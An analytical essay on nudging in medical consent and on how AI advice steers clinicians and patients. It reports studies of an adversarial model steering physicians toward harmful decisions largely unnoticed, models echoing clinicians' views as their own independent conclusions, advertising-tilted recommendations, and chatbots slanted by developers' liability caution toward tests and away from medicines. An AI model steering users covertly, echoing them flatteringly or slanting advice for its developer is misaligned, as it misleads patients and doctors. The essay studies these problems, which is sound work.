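*Critical Care Physicians' Perspectives on Nudging in Communication* (Soled, Cummings and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 54 intensive care doctors at three Boston hospitals. Many regarded nudging as part of their job. They thought patients and families expected guidance from someone who had seen similar cases, and one doctor said of nudging, "It's part of the contract." Another thought it would be unethical not to nudge, because a doctor who offers to do whatever the family decides is only a technician. Others were uneasy,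 including one who called nudging "a little manipulative" and thought that doctors who have a view should state it openly.

Younger doctors worried more about manipulation, while those with over 20 years' experience tended to see nudging as inevitable and often helpful. Experience may have taught the older doctors when families need guidance, or may just have made them used to giving it. Interviews can't show which explanation is right, and they record what doctors say about their conversations rather than what happens in them. Forty-five of the 54 doctors had no formal training in nudging.

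A doctor's sincere belief that a nudge is for the patient's good may be unreliable. One participant said that physicians tend to rate quality of life lower than patients and families do. Soled and colleagues also cite a study about a critically ill patient with cancer, in which physicians approved more of a nudge towards hospice than of one towards chemotherapy, while non-clinicians approved more of the nudge towards chemotherapy.

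Soled and colleagues list conditions that make a nudge easier to justify, such as a trusting relationship and an easy way to choose differently. Two of the conditions conflict, because a nudge is supposed to be more justified when a bad decision would do more harm, but also when the stakes are lower. In intensive care, the stakes are high, so a bad decision usually does great harm. Some of the doctors dealt with this by becoming more openly directive as the stakes rose. That seems right to me, because a family can argue with a recommendation more easily than with a choice of words.

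The effect of such choices can be large. Inarimori and Maeda (2026), in *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR*, studied decisions about "do not attempt resuscitation" orders, under which staff don't try to restart a patient's heart or breathing. They asked people in Japan to imagine that their elderly mother was in a coma and unlikely to improve. When her doctor mentioned that life-saving measures might prolong her life slightly, 53% chose to go without them, compared with 79% when the doctor mentioned that the measures might make her suffer more. The analysis included 167 people.

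These sentences report different facts, unlike "90% survive" and "10% die", so each doctor left out something relevant. In a follow-up, all 332 participants read both facts, and only the order varied. Agreement was 76% when the suffering was mentioned last and 73% when the longer life was mentioned last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparing separate experiments is risky, but the results suggest that a clinician editing an AI draft should worry more about missing facts than about the order of the facts it includes.

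Inarimori and Maeda also conclude that people accept these orders more readily when the doctor describes care without resuscitation as "natural", but their experiment doesn't establish this. Both versions of the doctor's explanation contained the word, and the difference between them (79% against 73%) wasn't statistically significant.

They warn that withholding relevant information may amount to "fraudulent disclosure", which undermines consent, and that doctors must never phrase things selectively to suit the hospital. But they would allow a doctor to leave out the small chance that resuscitation succeeds if mentioning it would mislead the family, since television dramas have led many people to overestimate it. Correcting the overestimate would usually be better, because a doctor who has time to mention the chance also has time to say how small it is.

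### AI advice in a doctor's voice

A doctor can also pass on someone else's influence. Suppose a drug advertisement has made an AI tool favour one of two suitable drugs. The doctor sees only the recommendation, finds it reasonable and prescribes the drug. Nobody has lied, but the choice looks to the patient like the doctor's own opinion, so the patient has no reason to ask about advertising.

The doctor's involvement hides where the advice came from and also makes it more persuasive. In Greenspan's terms, patients give doctors a licence to influence them that they haven't given to software companies. *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, an interview study about mental health care, reports that physicians expected AI recommendations to need a physician's "stamp of approval". That approval is useful to a patient if the doctor has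 examined the advice. If the doctor has only glanced at it, the patient would be better off knowing that it came from a machine.

People can't always tell which of their ideas came from an AI. The data specialists whose choices largely followed an AI agent's coin flip rarely mentioned the agent when they explained those choices. Clinicians may still feel confident that they filter what they read. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, one trainee said of using LLMs, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," which may well be true of that trainee.

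The obvious remedy is to tell the patient about the AI, but someone has to decide when its influence matters. Di Palma and colleagues say that AI influence is material when a clinician uses the output as a reason to select, exclude or prioritise an option, or to decide how urgent care is. This definition covers the advertised drug. It may not cover a surgeon who had already decided to recommend an operation and only took the sentence "90% survive" from an AI draft, because the sentence wasn't her reason for recommending it.

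Mourão and Juliasse's broader rule for consent is that patients should know when AI is shaping how the information is organised. They worry that an LLM's confident tone and apparent completeness can strengthen framing effects. Their rule would cover the borrowed sentence, though a general notice wouldn't tell the patient which sentence to question.

### Asking permission to nudge

If doctors will steer patients anyway, they could ask for permission first. Abernethy argues that a doctor may use nudges in end-of-life decisions if the doctor aims to help the patient choose as rationally as possible by the patient's own values, and explains beforehand what her involvement could include.

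The doctor first gives the basic medical information as neutrally as she can. She then asks whether the patient also wants her to take part in the decision. She explains the advantages and dangers of her involvement, including that patients tend to defer to doctors and that a doctor's wording can sway a patient without either of them noticing. She also discloses her relevant biases and conflicts of interest. If the patient accepts, the doctor asks whether she may challenge the patient's views and values and whether the patient wants a recommendation. The patient can change her mind at any point.

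The doctor may then do fairly little. If one relative's terrible death dominates the patient's thinking, the doctor could describe other cases vividly enough to compete with it. But if the doctor comes to believe one treatment suits the patient best, she should recommend it and give her reasons instead of nudging the patient. If the patient has declined recommendations, the doctor should neither recommend nor nudge. Abernethy therefore permits nudges towards careful thinking and almost never towards a particular treatment, so his argument wouldn't justify a surgeon saying only "90% survive".

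He also argues that agreeing to the process makes the individual techniques acceptable. A patient who consents to surgery doesn't have to approve each incision. The comparison is imperfect, because another surgeon can usually tell afterwards whether an incision was appropriate. A patient may never learn that a doctor framed something for her, let alone whether the framing kept to the agreed terms. If disclosed nudges work about as well as undisclosed ones, she can't rely on the warning to protect her either.

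Critics may object that patients will accept the doctor's involvement only because they defer to her. Abernethy answers that the doctor must not recommend either arrangement, and that consent influenced by deference can still be valid. We don't usually think a surgeon wrongs a patient who agreed to an operation largely because a doctor advised it.

His argument covers only doctors who have the time and skill for such conversations and patients who know and trust them. He claims that the practice wouldn't wrong these patients, but not that doctors ought to adopt it. AI would complicate the practice further, because a doctor can disclose her own biases but not those of an AI draft whose instructions she has never seen.

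### Letting an LLM support the patient directly

Doctors can correct AI advice, but *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) argues that AI could also help patients make decisions that are more their own. Neil Levy, who defended nudges as recommendations, is a co-author. The paper points out that nobody buys a house after a single talk with the estate agent; people also consult websites, relatives and lawyers. It calls this support scaffolding and considers it part of how anyone decides well. Yet formal medical consent often rests on one conversation with a doctor.

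An LLM could explain a procedure at midnight in the patient's first language, and answer questions that she thinks are too trivial for a surgeon. It could help her make a vague wish, such as not wanting to be a burden, specific enough to help her choose between treatments. It might also relieve some social pressure. *RESPECT*, which describes a chatbot for research consent, notes that people's decisions may reflect deference to authority or a wish to look like a "model" participant. Allen and colleagues suggest that more patients might refuse treatment after talking to an LLM, because saying no to an LLM carries no social risk.

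One proposed hybrid consent process keeps the physician involved. The patient first discusses her goals and values with a physician, then works through the decision with a consent application, taking as long as she likes. The application writes a report on her questions, her concerns and any gaps in her understanding. The physician reads it, talks to her about whatever remains unclear, and confirms her consent. Dababneh and colleagues, who reviewed studies of AI in consent, likewise would leave clinical judgment, empathy and the recognition of vulnerable patients to people.

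The application's report to the physician is the weak point because it can repeat the application's omissions. If the application never mentioned the risk of bleeding, its report may not list bleeding as a gap, and a busy physician who follows the report won't raise it either. By the time the physician returns, the patient may also have spent hours with the application. A short checklist of essential facts, written by people who haven't seen the conversation, would be a useful safeguard against such omissions.

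Allen and colleagues accept that an LLM could steer people. Its questions about values might suggest how much quality of life a patient should give up for a longer life before she has decided for herself. They reply that doctors have biases too, and that an LLM's are easier to audit. A hospital could search thousands of transcripts to see how often the system gave survival rates without death rates, whereas few surgeons record what they say. This is a real advantage, but an audit of the system's output can show that it gives survival rates more often without showing why.

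It is harder to tell whether the influence is good. Good support should change some choices, so comparing the choices of patients who did and didn't use the LLM is not enough. Allen and colleagues propose measuring whether the decision fits the patient's stated values and stays stable, and whether she remembers the key facts, feels the decision was hers, and can explain it.

Someone who had read only "90% survive" might do well on all of these measures. She could remember the figure, stick to her decision, feel in charge, and explain that she wants more years with her grandchildren. Only checking the text itself, which Allen and colleagues also recommend, would reveal that it omitted the death rate.

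*Augmenting research consent* considers a wider range of arrangements for research consent. An LLM could supplement the present process, replace the information sheet, replace the conversation with a researcher, replace both, or combine these roles. In every arrangement, the researchers would remain as accountable as if they had sought consent themselves. The paper's rule of thumb, which seems rather lenient given the Boston interviews, is that an LLM should be neither more nor less persuasive than a person seeking consent.

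### When the clinician and the AI disagree

A clinician who checks AI advice will sometimes think it is wrong. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical Dr Parker, who is treating a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker would rather give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and, after bad experiences, worried about bleeding.

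Other writers have suggested that doctors should defer to the AI, overrule it, or get a second opinion from another doctor. Pozzi and colleagues find all three too crude as general rules. Deferring treats a system's accuracy as expertise and may mean ignoring what the patient told Dr Parker. Many official guidelines require that doctors be able to overrule AI but don't explain when they should, and a doctor who does it too readily loses useful information. A second doctor takes time to find and may suggest yet another treatment.

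They recommend asking where the disagreement comes from. Dr Parker and the system may have different evidence, since she has seen the patient and it may have relied mainly on the scan. They may weigh the same evidence differently, for example the earlier bleeding. Or they may differ about values, since both recommendations are cautious but one guards against another clot and the other against a haemorrhage. More data could settle a disagreement about evidence, but if the disagreement is about which danger is worse, Dr Parker should ask the patient.

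In one outcome that Pozzi and colleagues describe, Dr Parker takes the system's advice into account and prescribes a short course of blood thinners. This may be sensible, but a compromise isn't automatically safer than either original plan, and it needs its own medical justification. Compromise is a particularly poor response to steering, because if a manufacturer had set up the system to favour blood thinners, prescribing a short course would still sell some. Di Palma and colleagues' question about the system's objective should therefore come before any compromise.

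Pozzi and colleagues also warn that a doctor and an AI who agree may both be wrong, while each seems to confirm the other. Their agreement is even weaker evidence if the doctor read the AI's advice before forming a view. The German trainees typically worked out their own diagnosis before consulting the LLM, which makes its agreement more informative.

Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure for all disagreements, which is reasonable but gives a doctor in a busy emergency department little guidance. They think Dr Parker has a duty to tell the patient about the clot, even if she decides not to treat it. She could also mention that the system recommended treating it. This would alarm some patients, but it would let the patient see that the decision is a choice between two dangers.

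### Three surgeons and one sentence

Suppose an AI tool has drafted "90% survive" for a patient who is still deciding whether to have an operation and hasn't heard the death rate. One surgeon repeats the sentence as written. Another adds that 10% die. A third asks what she fears most, and she says she is more afraid of surviving but having to move into a nursing home than of dying. This surgeon gives her both figures and then explains how many patients can live alone afterwards.

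| Test | Repeats the sentence | Adds the death rate | Asks what she fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Doubtful: she can't easily see the framing or where it came from | Passes | Passes |
| Easy resistibility | Doubtful: the surgeon's authority makes the framing harder to discount | Passes | Passes unless the surgeon plays on the fear |
| Process rationality | Disputed, as it was for the written page | Passes | Passes, and probably helps most |
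| Giving reasons | Passes only if the surgeon means it as a recommendation | Passes | Passes |
| Interpersonal justification | Probably fails, as the written page did | Passes | Passes if the answer guides what the surgeon explains |

A surgeon who repeats the sentence "90% survive" may do more harm than the written page, where it is one statement among many. When she says it, it sounds like advice, even if she is only reading it out and has no view about whether this patient should have the operation.

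Adding the death rate takes a few seconds, but it corrects only that sentence. If the tool also listed surgery first and gave the complications half a line, that slant remains. The second surgeon also does not learn that this patient cares more about living at home than about either figure.

Asking about fear reveals this, but it also shows the surgeon where the patient is vulnerable. A surgeon who wanted the patient to agree could reply, "Then you can't afford to wait," without knowing whether waiting makes a nursing home more likely. That would exploit the patient's anxiety and fail Kiener's test more clearly than the original sentence did. A kind surgeon could also fail it by talking so much about the nursing home that she never said that 10% die.

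## Whether clinicians notice and resist steering by AI

Relying on clinicians to protect patients from slanted AI advice assumes that they will recognise it and set it aside. A surgeon, for example, can add the death rate to "90% survive" only if she notices that it is missing. Researchers have tested the assumption on several hundred physicians, and most of the results count against it.

### An adviser that steers towards harm

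Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues reported the most direct test in October 2026, in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. The participants were 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines, all with expertise in neurocritical care, which is intensive care for serious conditions of the brain and nervous system. They made a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment in anonymised neurocritical care cases, with help from an AI model.

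Each physician used the same model in two conditions without knowing that the conditions differed. The model steered them towards correct options in the aligned condition and towards harmful ones in the adversarial condition. Expert consensus had determined which options were correct and which were harmful. Every physician went through both conditions, so the results can't be due to one group having weaker physicians.

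The model had a target at 2,485 decision points. Physicians made harmful decisions at 2% of these with the aligned model and at 49% with the adversarial one, while correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Twenty-one physicians made at least one harmful decision with the aligned model, compared with 190 with the adversarial model.

Of those 190 physicians, 141 reported nothing unusual about the adversarial AI, and only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation. The other 49 reported something odd but had still made at least one harmful decision, perhaps before they became suspicious. Nonalgorithmic similarly reported that lay users of a misaligned adviser mostly called it helpful.

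Clinical experience didn't clearly protect against steering by the AI, which suggests that a hospital can't solve the problem by having its most senior doctor read the AI's advice. Expertise may still help, since the experiment didn't include laypeople, who might have done even worse.

The aligned model also steered the physicians, so 83% isn't the rate at which they would have decided correctly on their own. Part of the fall to 25% may come from losing good advice rather than receiving bad advice. This matters less for the harmful decisions, unless neurocritical care specialists often choose harmful options without advice.

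Barrit and colleagues conclude that a doctor's expertise and authority to decide aren't enough to make conversational AI safe in medicine. That seems right when the model is actively working against the doctor.

### Mistakes without a hidden aim

Most medical AI presumably isn't instructed to harm anyone, but it still makes mistakes. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan to see whether training helps doctors catch them. In the trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on using LLMs and evaluating their output. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which were accurate for half the physicians and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half.

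Physicians given accurate advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The first group also chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong answer. Half the cases in the second group had no planted errors, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the physicians scored more than 20 points lower on those.

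*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerves and muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal, and cited an electrical muscle test result that wasn't in the case notes. A physician who thought to reread the notes could easily have detected the mistake.

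The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. It shows only that 20 hours of training didn't make physicians immune.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2023, before doctors commonly used chatbots. As Bihorac recounts, they asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to assess cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on restored little of the lost accuracy.

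This older study measured how well the clinicians did without AI, so it can show that biased advice was worse than none. The result about explanations also gives reason to doubt that transparency will solve the problem. Clinicians could see on the highlighted X-ray which areas the model had relied on, but they still had to work out that the model was wrong.

### Why doctors follow a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should have led to a different conclusion, so following a good adviser doesn't count as bias. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 US physicians on written cases in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, while the AI system alone scored close to 90%. A physician who copied the system's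 answers would have scored higher than the average physician working without it.

Deference to an AI becomes a bias when it continues after evidence shows that the AI is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) put 223 physicians in this situation in two experiments. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

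The patients' labels were unrelated to whether they recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each type of patient, from 0 to 100.

| Measure | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating for both |
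|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels influenced whom the physicians treated, and this limited what they could learn. A physician who gives a drug to nearly all the "highly sensitive" patients sees many recoveries but rarely finds out how such patients do without it. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI made no clear difference to how often they used the drug, so scepticism about AI may not protect a doctor much from being steered.

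Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have deferred for good reasons. They knew nothing about this invented disease, and medical training teaches doctors to respect established classifications. These reasons justify the early treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

It is also unclear how much the effect depended on attributing the labels to AI. An earlier version of the study, with lay volunteers, didn't explicitly attribute the labels to AI and produced the same pattern, so people may simply trust labels whatever their source.

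Time pressure makes checking harder. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) write in *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* that most diagnostic errors come from cognitive biases and from conditions such as time pressure and uncertainty, rather than from ignorance of medicine. The two most common biases are anchoring (sticking to a first impression) and premature closure (reaching a conclusion before considering the necessary evidence). Both seem to be more common in experts.

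An AI system that presents a finished diagnosis can encourage both biases, because it supplies a first impression and a reason to stop looking. This might help explain why experience gave no clear protection in the neurocritical care experiment. But the evidence on time pressure is indirect. The physicians in Pakistan all had the same limit of about twelve minutes per case, so the trial can't show whether they would have caught more errors with more time.

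Clinicians lose another warning sign when AI argues fluently. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a 2026 interview study, a consultant surgeon said a junior doctor's mistakes are usually detectable, partly from "the uncertainty in their voice". AI may give a wrong answer without hesitation. Seventeen of the 22 participants worried about such confident errors.

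Yesil Science's *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (2026) summarises an experiment in which twenty physicians at four German hospitals each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5. Two made true claims and two made false claims backed by plausible explanations. The physicians said they would act on 78% of the true abstracts and 57% of the false ones. They gave both kinds similar scores for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar.

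The experiment doesn't establish Yesil Science's claim that polished prose was to blame, because all the abstracts were polished. The physicians also did somewhat better than the headline suggests, since they were 20 percentage points less willing to act on false claims, although with only 80 ratings this difference could be due to chance. It may be unfair to expect anyone to detect an invented result from an abstract alone. A careful doctor would look up the study, but the experiment didn't measure whether the physicians would do so.

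### Influence without a recommendation

Doctors don't accept everything a computer suggests. Several research groups have built AI systems that recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. As of April 2026, no hospital had adopted them, partly because their advice didn't fit how experts make these decisions. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a second opinion may have little influence if it arrives after the doctor has formed a judgment.

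They therefore studied smaller pieces of AI information, which they call reasoning cues. A cue might highlight an unusual feature of the case, show what other clinicians did with similar patients, or predict whether a patient will need a second-line drug under a particular plan. They designed eight types of cue, observed and interviewed six intensive care teams, and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while using the cues to decide how to treat complex sepsis cases.

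Some of the cues helped physicians resolve a contradiction in the evidence, some prompted them to consider alternatives, and some led them to prefer a particular plan. Physicians valued a cue when it addressed the part of the decision they needed help with, suited their current goals and added to what they already knew.

Sivaraman and colleagues aimed to design better tools, not to study manipulation, but their findings make it harder to say what resisting AI would involve. A physician can reject a recommendation to give fluids, but she can't reject the statement that most colleagues gave fluids in similar cases, because it may be true. The statement could still influence her as much as a recommendation would. Such a cue is a salience or informational nudge aimed at the physician. Someone could promote one treatment by choosing which true cues to display, and the physician might find all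 of them useful.

Thinking aloud also reveals only the influences that people can put into words. A physician who never mentions a cue may have ignored it or been influenced by it without realising.

### When the AI agrees with the doctor

If a doctor who doubts her own judgment tells an AI model what she thinks and asks whether it agrees, the model may just repeat her view. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published medical cases. Each model first analysed a case alone, then received the same case with a clinician's reasoning attached and an instruction to do its own analysis.

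After seeing an expert's reasoning, the models listed at least three of the same diagnoses as the expert in 93.5% of runs, up from 65.8%. For recommended next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Lopez and colleagues call this content steering, because the models presented the clinician's ideas as their own independent conclusions.

Models' tendency to echo the clinician helps when the clinician is right. When given expert reasoning, which included the correct diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. When the clinician's list left it out, they found it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o, an old model, lost 29.8 points and repeated 77.8% of the suggested steps that physicians had rated as potentially fatal. The versions of Gemini 3 Pro with more reasoning lost almost no accuracy, so newer models may be less prone to repeating clinicians' errors,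 though some still do.

When an AI model echoes a doctor's opinion, the doctor will feel more confident without having any better reason to be. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time about whether a patient has a blood clot, and a model is right 85% of the time. If they judge separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in about 64% of cases and both are wrong in about 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. But if the model adopts whatever the doctor has told it, their agreement is right only 75% of the time.

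Senior doctors may get the least independent check from AI. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 308 exam-style questions. Claude Sonnet 5 switched to an answer 3.5% of the time when it came from a medical student and 14.4% of the time when the same answer came from a specialist in the field. Arguments had more effect than rank, and a plausible but fabricated argument changed about 30% of the models' initially correct answers to the wrong one.

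These were scripted messages rather than real conversations, but Everett and colleagues saw the same thing with physicians. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI saw them first, and 3% of the time when the AI gave its opinion first. The physician's input sometimes influenced the AI even though the researchers had told it to disregard that input.

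### The legal risk of overruling AI

Even a doctor who spots bad advice may hesitate to reject it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. Mock jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI system had flagged the problem (72.9% in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case) than when it had agreed with the radiologist.

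Fewer jurors ruled against the doctor after learning the AI system's error rate. Without that information, they may have assumed that only a careless doctor would ignore the system.

In both cases, the AI was right and the doctor was wrong. The figures don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who harmed a patient by acting on a false alarm. But a radiologist who has read about this research has a reason to order another scan whenever the AI flags something, even if she is fairly sure nothing is there. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which costs money and frightens patients.

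A doctor who risks a lawsuit by ignoring AI advice has an incentive to follow it, which is particularly unhelpful if someone has set up the tool to favour more tests or procedures. For her, the advice is more than a nudge, because a nudge must be easy to avoid. The patient would probably never learn that her doctor ordered a scan to reduce the risk of being sued.

### From simulated cases to ordinary practice

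All these experiments used written, recorded or invented cases, and nobody's health depended on the answers. In practice, a doctor can examine the patient, order another test and see whether the treatment is working. Nurses and pharmacists may also question a dangerous order. These checks would presumably have caught some of the harmful decisions in the neurocritical care experiment.

But ordinary practice also has conditions that could make clinicians less likely to notice or resist steering. A doctor on a night shift is more tired than a volunteer in a study, and if a tool has been right for months, she has a good reason to stop checking it. Study participants may also be unusually alert because they know someone is studying them. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

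The adversarial model shows what can happen when a model steers doctors towards harm, but not how often that occurs. The 49% is therefore not an estimate of the share of AI-assisted decisions that go wrong in hospitals.

Ordinary AI often improves decisions while introducing some new mistakes. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, physicians used reports to classify deposits in neck arteries. With help from the model DeepSeek-R1, the junior physicians' most common error fell from 88 readings to 21, but 33 of their 800 readings (4.1%) changed from right to wrong with AI. When Everett and colleagues gave physicians an AI second opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 36% of cases and worsened in 8%.

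Commercial influence lies between honest mistakes and deliberate harm. Expertise does little to protect a doctor when an advertisement has tilted a model towards one of several suitable drugs, as in the tests Shryock reported. The harmful options in the adversarial experiment should have been easier to catch, since experts agreed that they were harmful. If specialists miss those, they will probably miss a tilt towards one of two acceptable drugs, or a summary framed only as "90% survive".

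### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most common advice is for doctors to form their own view before consulting AI. In a review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, W. Michael Brode recommends this and asks developers to build it into their software. Forming a view first should reduce anchoring, but the results so far are disappointing. Bihorac cites an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI system became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgment first didn't make them more accurate overall.

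Everett and colleagues also compared the two orders. Physicians averaged 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But this was a good system, and making doctors more independent of good advice may lower their scores. The trial doesn't show which order is safer when the advice is bad.

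A doctor who decides on a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and keeps hers from the AI, also has two separate opinions to compare. Bihorac suggests that a hospital buying a diagnostic tool should ask for a demonstration in which the physician and the AI each record an impression before either sees the other's. The doctor would lose this advantage if the software required her to enter her diagnosis before it gave its own.

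If a clinician shares her view with the AI, she can say how unsure she is. Lopez and colleagues found that stating the clinician's uncertainty helped three newer models recover the accuracy they had lost to misleading reasoning, without losing the benefit of expert reasoning. They also ran each model 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs, which cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%. Both methods address only the mistakes that the AI picks up from the clinician, so they don't protect her from the AI's own mistakes.

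The most encouraging result for doctors has come from attaching a warning to the AI's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of three other language models' assessments.

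Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small. The researchers tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which one helped.

The traffic light is itself a nudge, and a fairly good one by the usual standards, because the physician can see it, knows what it is for, and can ignore it. It also gives her a reason to look again at a particular recommendation, which is more useful than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

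The warning's weakness is that it relies on other AI models making different mistakes from the adviser. If the same drug advertisement has influenced all four models, the light may turn green for the advertised drug, and the doctor will trust the recommendation more than she would have without the light. A company that controlled both the adviser and the light could make this happen deliberately. The planted errors in the trial were also fixed in advance, whereas the adversarial model in the neurocritical care experiment could respond to what each physician said. To find out whether the warnings would work against such a model, a hospital would have to repeat that experiment with the lights switched on.

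## What happens when patients consult AI themselves or learn that their doctor did

A warning beside an AI recommendation can help only if a clinician reads the recommendation before the patient does. If a patient asks a chatbot about her symptoms before an appointment, her doctor may never learn what it advised. Doctors also lose some control when they tell a patient that they consulted AI themselves, because she may then trust them more or less than their advice deserves.

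### A chatbot before the appointment

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, from 2 June to 3 July 2025. When patients booked online with any of 117 doctors, the researchers randomly gave half of them a link to a medical chatbot. The analysis covers 11,666 completed visits. Patients booked about a day ahead on average, and a typical consultation lasted nine minutes.

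Patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had a link to it. They seldom asked it about treatment, mentioning medicines in 11% of their messages and tests in 9%. The chatbot discussed medicines and tests in nearly 60% of its replies each, but it handled the two topics very differently.

| Topic | Chatbot recommended it without caution | Chatbot gave a caution | Share of all visits | Change with the link |
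|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 94.5% | 3.3% | 23% | +2.7 points |
| Medicines generally | 19.1% | 69.7% | 87% | −4.6 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 3.8% | 90.8% | 18% | −2.2 points |
| Antibiotics | 7.8% | 87.6% | 13% | −1.5 points |

The chatbot percentages are shares of the replies that mentioned the topic. The chatbot percentages for medicines in general exclude traditional medicine and antibiotics, while the figures for visits include every prescription.

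The changes are averages over everyone with the link, most of whom never used it. If the link affected only the patients who used it, using the chatbot lowered the chance of a prescription by 27 percentage points and raised the chance of a test by 16 points. These are large effects for a tool that labelled its information "for reference only". They apply to people who chose to use the chatbot, who were more often young, male and employed than the other patients.

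It is unclear whether the patients were better off. Doctors in China overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the prescriptions they didn't write were probably unnecessary, but others may have been for drugs that patients needed. Total spending did not clearly change. Patients with the link were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, which could mean they recovered sooner or just saw less point in going back.

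In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients with the link intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without it. Fewer patients with the link were very satisfied (83.3% against about 86%), though this difference could be due to chance. Doctors who saw patients with the link tended to report less compliance, though they found these patients clearer about their symptoms.

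Only 13% of patients answered the survey. If respondents used the chatbot as rarely as other patients did, the fall in intended compliance would mean that the chatbot had discouraged about a third of its users from planning to comply, which seems too many. Hospital records showed no difference in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests.

### How a developer's caution reaches the prescription

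Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's slant to developers' fear of liability. A company risks a lawsuit if its chatbot recommends a drug that harms someone, but if the chatbot recommends an unnecessary test, the patient or the health system pays for it. They note that one aim of OpenAI's published guidelines for its models was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm.

They also sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models. All six recommended tests without caution at least 92% of the time, but they recommended medicines without caution only 10% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues argue that the models wouldn't differ so much if their caution simply reflected medical evidence. That is a fair point about medicines, but not about tests, where the models nearly agreed. A careful doctor answering a stranger's message might also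 suggest a test and hesitate to recommend a drug, so ordinary prudence could explain part of the pattern.

Whatever the motive, the caution can pass through several people without any of them choosing it. For example, a developer might train a model to attach warnings to medicines, and a hospital might offer it to patients to help them prepare for appointments. A patient with a cough reads that antibiotics have risks and that a blood test would be useful, so she asks her doctor for the test. The doctor, who has nine minutes and no strong objection, orders it.

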